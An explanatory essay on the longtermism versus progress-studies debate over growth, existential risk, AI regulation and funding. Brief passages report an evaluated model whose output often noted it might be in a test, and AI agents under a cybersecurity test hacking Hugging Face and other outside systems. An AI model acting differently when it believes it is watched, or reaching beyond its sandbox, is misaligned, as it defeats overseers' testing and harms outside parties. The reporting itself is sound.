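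Faster progress can also be disastrous if safety improves at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. In another of their examples, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks roughly as the inverse square of time. If technology grows as the square root of time, X is finite. If it grows as time to the power 1.5, the hazard falls too slowly, so X is infinite and the chance of survival drops to zero. Treaties that take decades to negotiate might improve safety on this kind of schedule. Differential progress is meant to prevent technology from outpacing safety in this way.

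In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, growth and safety don't conflict. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary on the paper, there may be a limit to how much speed is safe if faster experimentation raises transition risk. The safest rate is still above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

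In a simple model, whether faster progress reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on how much of today's hazard comes from existing technology and how much from new research. Let s be the yearly hazard from existing technology and cg² the yearly hazard from new research, where g is the speed of progress and c is a constant. The time needed to get through a stage is proportional to 1/g, so the total risk over that stage is proportional to s/g + cg, which is lowest when the two yearly hazards are equal. The safest speed is therefore twice the present one if existing technology causes 80 percent of today's hazard, but a third of the present one if it causes only 10 percent.

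Trammell discussed this split in 2020, in the comments on Aschenbrenner's draft. Another commenter had used Ord's estimates to argue that ending growth would cut this century's risk from about 19 percent to between 0.3 and 4 percent, partly by preventing advanced AI. Trammell replied that most of the risk in Ord's estimates comes from technology that doesn't exist yet. He guessed that most of the present hazard, say 80 percent, came from things like nuclear stockpiles and climate instability. In that case, stopping growth would reduce a hazard of 1 percent a century only to 0.8 percent. Someone who thinks AI research has since become the main danger would choose a very different split and could use the same reasoning to argue for slowing down.

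### Whether anyone will buy the safety

Longtermists, like advocates of growth, need the danger to fall. If it never does, saving humanity this century is worth far less, as with Cowen's 700 years. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher Thorstad argues that the longtermist case therefore depends on the danger being temporary, a "time of perils" that humanity can get through. He thinks Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve is probably the best argument for such a period, but he has several objections to it.

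In the early draft, consumption causes the danger. Thorstad replies that the worst risks longtermists fear, such as rogue AI and engineered pathogens, come from advances in technology, whether or not people consume more. The 2024 version instead makes the hazard rise with technology itself, and Aschenbrenner and Trammell believe it withstands his criticism.

Thorstad also points out that safety technology can be dangerous. A system that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one toward it. The rewrite doesn't fully answer this objection, because it assumes that society can always become safer by spending enough. If that is false, catastrophe is unavoidable in the model.

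The most serious objection is to the assumption of a planner who chooses the best policy for the whole world. Carl Shulman, whose criticism a commenter quoted under the 2019 draft, argues that this assumes away "approximately all of the problem". Such a planner would never have built nuclear arsenals and would have prepared well enough to stop COVID-19. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear one another, and they may keep doing so however rich they become.

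Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of growth, but they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. Their appendix gives some reason to think the failure is severe. It uses an estimate by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years, about 0.06 percent of the world's consumption, would cut the decade's existential risk by at least 5 percent. If that is even roughly right, governments could reduce the risk very cheaply and are not doing so. The basic state-risk result doesn't depend on good policy, but without good policy there is much less reason to expect the hazard to fall.

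Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their paper is no argument against regulating dangerous technologies. In their model, one of the main ways growth improves safety is by bringing strict regulation sooner. James Pethokoukis, a writer who favors faster progress, nevertheless used the paper in *AI acceleration* (2025) to argue that moving faster on AI may be safer. But the paper's result applies when all technology speeds up together. If AI speeds up while protective technologies and institutions don't, this is closer to the example in which the chance of survival drops to zero.

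### How much AI risk growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for the growth that AI could bring. He treated extinction as a one-time risk, and Growiec and Prettner extend his approach to later disasters in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). They compare a world growing at 1.75 percent a year with one in which AI takes over the main decisions and either kills everyone immediately or raises growth to 30 percent. A planner who discounts the future at 3 percent a year would accept an extinction risk of up to 45 percent if γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 1, but only 0.28 percent if γ is 1.5 and 0.001 percent if γ is 2.

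At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, so rapid growth is very valuable. Above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, and people near it gain little from more wealth but would lose everything in an extinction. The Kuznets curve also depends on people gaining little from more consumption, since they will then give up a lot of it for safety. A high γ therefore helps make growth safer in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model but makes the AI gamble look worse in this one.

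The acceptable risk also depends on how close people already are to the ceiling. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. Trammell and Aschenbrenner put it at about nine times that level, to match estimates of how much people value an extra year of life. Using nine instead of 47,000 raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 21 percent at γ = 1.5, and from 0.001 percent to about 6 percent at γ = 2. A higher γ still makes the planner more cautious, but the tiny percentages depend on the doubtful figure of 47,000.

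Growiec and Prettner also assume that humanity faces no existential risk if AI doesn't take over. Suppose instead that other dangers pose a total existential risk of 0.1 percent a year and that AI would end them. A planner who discounts at 3 percent a year would then accept about a 3 percent chance of immediate extinction, even if AI brought no extra wealth. Their case for spending on safety is more robust than their exact limits on risk, because even a planner with a low γ, who would take the gamble, would pay a lot to reduce the risk first.

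## Whether dangerous technologies can be singled out and steered

Crawford's analogy of a car on the highway was mainly about steering. In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, he wrote that both movements think the trip is good, and that faster would be better as long as nobody crashes. Longtermists think the car is out of control and don't want to accelerate until someone can steer it better. Progress advocates think it is already slowing down, so they want to speed up and consider better steering secondary. Many of the other passengers are shouting to slow down and a few want to turn around, so progress advocates put a lot of effort into persuading people that forward is the right direction.

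Crawford asked whether longtermists consider new technology good or bad by default. He considered it good by default, though he thought people should watch for specific dangers and deal with them. He had the impression that some longtermists wanted to treat every technology as bad until someone showed that it made humanity safer.

### What longtermists want to slow

Most people who replied thought that progress is good but promoting it isn't the best use of additional money, or that a few fields, mainly advanced AI and parts of biology, should move more slowly than the rest. Someone could hold one of these views without the other, since they could want more money for safety research without wanting to slow any field, or want to stop one kind of experiment while supporting everything else. Hardly anyone thought that progress in general was harmful.

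One commenter built a toy model that shows how hard it is to tell whether the world's projects do more good than harm by default. In the model, project quality Q follows a bell curve. A good project adds Q³ to the world, while a bad one does damage that grows with the seventh power of Q, because destroying is easier than building. The expected total is negative if the average project is 0.6 standard deviations better than neutral, but positive if it is 0.7 better. That change lowers the share of bad projects only from 27 to 24 percent, and nobody can measure the world's projects that precisely.

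Judging particular fields may be easier. Another commenter argued that general growth does little to existential risk either way, because only a small part of it goes to the most dangerous activities or to preventing disasters. Synthetic biology matters for this purpose, while energy, farming and most of medicine hardly do. The commenter wrote that known technology couldn't yet kill most of the world's population, and that delaying that ability might let people avert it altogether or have better defenses ready before it arrived, such as widespread genetic sequencing to spot new pathogens. But a campaign against risky research would have to compete for money with safer laboratories, treaties and vaccines, so it would need to be narrow.

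The same commenter was much less keen on slowing AI. Whether delay would help depends on whether safety research is making the world better prepared or rivalry between countries is making it worse prepared. An attempt to slow AI would probably be weak, and someone less careful might build it elsewhere. Crawford accepted short moratoriums on particular lines of research, which biologists had already tried once or twice with genetic engineering. In 2021, then, the two sides were fairly close on what to slow, and mostly disagreed about where to put money and effort.

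### The next dollar

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the effective altruist careers organization 80,000 Hours, had asked Crawford why a longtermist should work on growth at all, since governments everywhere already make it a priority. In Crawford's thread, Todd wrote that the world spends about 2 percent of its output on research and development, and that Ord suggests spending 0.1 percent on reducing existential risk, about as much as people spend on ice cream. Even that would be roughly a thousand times what the world was spending to reduce existential risk.

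By those figures, research and development received about 20,000 times as much money as work on existential risk. The gap matters because funders tend to fund the best opportunities in a field first. Doubling the work on existential risk would have cost around $100 million a year, while doubling research and development would have cost around $2 trillion. Unless doubling research and development would do thousands of times as much good, the next dollar should go to reducing existential risk.

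The comparison is a little unfair to progress studies, which looks for ways to spend existing research money better, not for another $2 trillion. Todd agreed that this work is far more neglected than growth in general. He also thought that someone with an exceptional talent for it might achieve 10 to 100 times as much as they would elsewhere, enough to outweigh the average difference between the fields.

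The argument also weakens as safety budgets grow. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is the main funder associated with effective altruism. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). When Todd wrote to Crawford, he estimated funding for the whole field of AI safety at well under $100 million a year. Even so, $157 million is about 1/700 of Ord's target, so existential risk is still neglected by that standard.

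A problem's neglect is a reason to fund work on it only if that work can achieve something. In the comments under Daniel's post, Crawford said it was much more obvious that people could raise economic growth by one or two percentage points a year than that they could stop an AI catastrophe. Growth has a history, data and theory, and reformers can try something and adjust based on the results. An AI catastrophe lies almost entirely in the future and may not allow a second attempt. He worried that safety researchers would realize too late that they had been working on the wrong problem.

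A commenter who works on AI alignment could believe that growth was ten times as tractable as alignment, but not a thousand times. Both fields depend on proxies, because researchers can't build a superintelligence just to check whether it is safe or try a reform on the whole world to see whether output rises. Alignment researchers can test their ideas on existing systems within hours or weeks, while a change in science funding may take decades to show results. Growth researchers, however, have the better historical record. If the tenfold figure is about right, greater tractability offsets only a small part of the 20,000-fold difference in spending.

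But fast experiments are useful only if their proxies are reliable, and the proxies for AI have become less so. Crawford (2026) reported in February that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, had tried to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehavior, but it declined to give a formal assessment because the model's output so often included remarks that it might be in a test. A system that can detect tests may behave differently outside them, and running more of the same tests won't reveal the difference.

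### Who does the steering

In June 2024, Crawford debated the subject in an exchange of letters with Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk. By then the public argument over AI had become much more intense, and they spent more time on whether anyone could steer technology well than on whether steering was desirable.

Crawford thinks effective altruists see progress as almost unstoppable, so that if they tried as hard as they could to slow it, they might gain a decade or two in which to prevent human extinction. He sees progress as fragile, because most inventive periods in history soon ended and the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going. If progress is unstoppable, needless restrictions would delay it by a few years, but if it is fragile, they could help to end it, and it might not start again.

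They also disagree about forecasts. Effective altruists are usually willing to put a probability on an AI catastrophe, while Crawford says that progress advocates are more likely to refuse because there are too many unknown unknowns. Collier, who isn't a longtermist, objects that these probabilities lump together very different outcomes, from extinction to a future in which AI keeps humans on Earth as in a nature reserve. But she doesn't accept that the matter is unknowable, since most arguments about AI risk are about how existing systems will perform over the next few years or decades. Refusing to forecast at all means treating explosive change and centuries of business as usual as equally open possibilities, which she finds hard to believe. Someone who thinks the evidence points firmly against disaster is also making a claim about AI, and that claim needs its own evidence.

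Crawford prefers decentralized trial and error to planning by experts. He caricatures effective altruist funding as a spreadsheet with an absurdly precise answer, and progress funding as a search for brilliant people with crazy ideas. Collier replies that spreadsheets often make her notice things her intuition had missed, even when she throws away the result. She also estimates that diverting money from the best global health charities gives up about one life for every $3,000.

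Crawford agrees that progress doesn't have to speed up or slow down as a whole, and that people can and should influence which technologies get built, but he objects that they rarely know enough to do it. He had heard many people praise differential development in the abstract, but few work out what it would mean in a particular field. Collier gave the example of Bostrom, who thought when he introduced the idea that humanity might need to build advanced AI sooner, for protection against self-replicating nanotechnology. Anyone who acted on that advice would have sped up the technology that most longtermists now fear most.

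The example weakens the case for some kinds of steering more than others. Slowing or hastening a technology requires a forecast of which dangers will come first. Building defenses requires less foresight. Monitoring wastewater for viruses, for example, is useful whether the next pandemic comes from a laboratory or a market. Collier pointed out that the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose work on biological risk Crawford admires, mostly promotes tools of this kind, including security checks for machines that make DNA. Both movements like far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that could kill germs in occupied rooms. Effective altruists want it as protection against engineered pandemics, while progress advocates want it because colds and flu make people miss so many working days.

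Crawford fears that without detailed plans, the wish to steer a technology quickly turns into a demand to slow or stop it, and he thought this was already happening with AI. He supports thorough testing before companies release a model, monitoring afterward, and policies that commit companies in advance to stronger safeguards as their systems become more capable. He also wants better defenses against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI causes them. He opposes requiring AI systems to get a new agency's approval before release, especially if the agency demanded proof of safety. He also opposes licenses for AI chips, computing clusters or training runs, and any global system for tracking them.

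Collier didn't defend every measure on his second list. She said effective altruists have no common policy, and she wasn't committed to supporting or opposing any particular one. But she thought competent regulators could help an industry, as they have in aviation. She conceded that safety campaigns can go wrong. Americans in the 1970s had good reason to fear nuclear weapons and fallout, yet that fear contributed to regulation that crippled nuclear power. She could easily imagine people making the same mistake with AI.

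### AI in 2026

Daniel expected AI to accelerate progress whatever anyone did about science funding. This has held up well for AI research and software. In the March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, admitted that people who expected advanced AI soon had made better predictions than he had. The research group METR, which measures AI ability by how long a task takes a human expert, was running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models. Crawford wrote the same month that some programmers had stopped writing code and left it to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. He had built several apps this way. AI systems were also proving open mathematical conjectures by then and have since settled far more famous ones.

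These results are strongest where a computer can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended research. When they had leading AI agents write papers about AI, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. This result applies only to the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

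Faster AI research also doesn't automatically mean faster economic growth. Code, proofs and test scores measure what AI can do, while growth depends on how the rest of the economy uses it. If a new drug took four years to discover and eight years to test in patients, AI that made discovery instantaneous would still leave eight years of testing. Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, so it can transform society without being treated as a new species. In the 2026 essay, they and Bommasani expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organizations will set the pace of change.

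If they are right, Daniel's argument about priorities needs revising. He thought growth reforms would add little to an acceleration that was coming anyway. But if AI produces more discoveries than institutions can use, a reform that makes clinical trials faster becomes more valuable. Progress advocates have worked on such reforms for years.

AI agents also began causing the kind of trouble longtermists had warned about. In July 2026, a swarm of agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It was one of several cases that year in which agents under test got into outside systems. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, OpenAI asked two organizations to analyze the breach, including Redwood Research, which Coefficient had helped start and given $36 million the previous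 November.

The incident weakens Crawford's 2021 worry that AI safety offers no chance to make mistakes and correct them. The failure was serious but fell far short of catastrophe, and some of the investigators came from a field that donors had funded while the danger was still speculative. The incident also complicates his preference for testing, since the agents did the damage during a test. It doesn't show that slowing AI would have helped, because stronger barriers around the test might have been enough.

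### From steering to delay

Support for slowing AI has grown since 2021. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes a time when people worried about AI usually dismissed the idea with little thought. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its grim 2025 forecast, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. This looks like the slide Crawford warned about.

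*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that people need enough time at each stage of AI development to make sure the next generation of systems won't destroy humanity. AI can do much of the safety research, but that research still takes time. Pethokoukis's case for moving faster, in *AI acceleration*, holds for the state risk from systems already in use. But if most of the danger comes from developing the next system, and people use the time before it to prepare, hurrying increases the danger.

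A government can identify a technology it considers dangerous and still fail to control it precisely. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes a 2026 US government order requiring Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employs, from its two most capable models. Within hours, the company had switched the models off for every customer, not just the foreign nationals covered by the order.

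Kapoor and colleagues want to rely less on controlling the technology. They say many of the AI industry's harshest critics share its leaders' belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and so see slowing AI as the main way to stay safe. They agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they expect powerful models to become widely available regardless, so they put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. This avoids much of the forecasting problem that Crawford raised. However, if institutions change slowly, they will also be slow to build defenses, and an AI system may cause harm before those defenses are ready. Their position therefore gives some support to delay where defenses are furthest behind.

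### Signs of convergence

In an earlier reply, collected in *All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*, Crawford called AI safety a real issue, but mostly a job for the people who build the technology. He also said that a sudden leap to superhuman AI was too speculative to reason about. In February 2026 he discussed research from Anthropic suggesting that AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI determinedly pursuing a wrong goal. He thought people had underrated such accidents, but he found the pursuit of a wrong goal no less worrying, because a more coherent AI would also be better at it.

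In the same digest, Crawford shared a call to strengthen cybersecurity, pandemic defenses and public institutions while there was still time. He also shared a complaint about a proposed New York law that would make real estate brokers who use AI file an annual assessment. The writer Dean Ball argued that such rules discourage ordinary users from experimenting. So Crawford's policy preferences had changed little since 2024, even though he was now sure that AI would change the world. Michael Nielsen (2024), a scientist at the Astera Institute, also looks for ways to "supply" safety alongside new technology, a problem he thinks civilization faces with genetic engineering and geoengineering as well as AI.

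The two sides have converged more in funding than in argument. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy started an Abundance and Growth Fund, with $120 million to spend over three years. According to *Coefficient Giving*, the funder's encyclopedia entry, some of the money came from Patrick Collison, who had helped name progress studies. The fund's director had worked at the Institute for Progress, as Coefficient Giving's *Matt Clancy* notes. Berger wrote a year later that he was excited to be "(finally)" doing more for growth. The funder has also built a tool to estimate what it should pay for a policy that would raise the rate of American technological progress by 5 percent for one year. The tool closely resembles Crawford's caricature of the spreadsheet.

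The growth fund's $40 million a year is about a quarter of what the same organization gave to technical AI safety in 2025. Open Philanthropy had earlier examined the case for growth to guide its work on global health and wellbeing, which it funds to improve people's lives in the nearer term. It has also long divided its money among different moral outlooks, which resembles the bargain Daniel described in 2021, where each worldview gets a share of the budget. The fund therefore does not mean that longtermists now believe growth is the best protection against extinction.

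The two causes now share a manager. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, to oversee both its growth fund and its work on American AI policy (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). He could now receive proposals both to license AI developers and to speed up drug approval, and would have to decide which technologies to accelerate and which to restrain.
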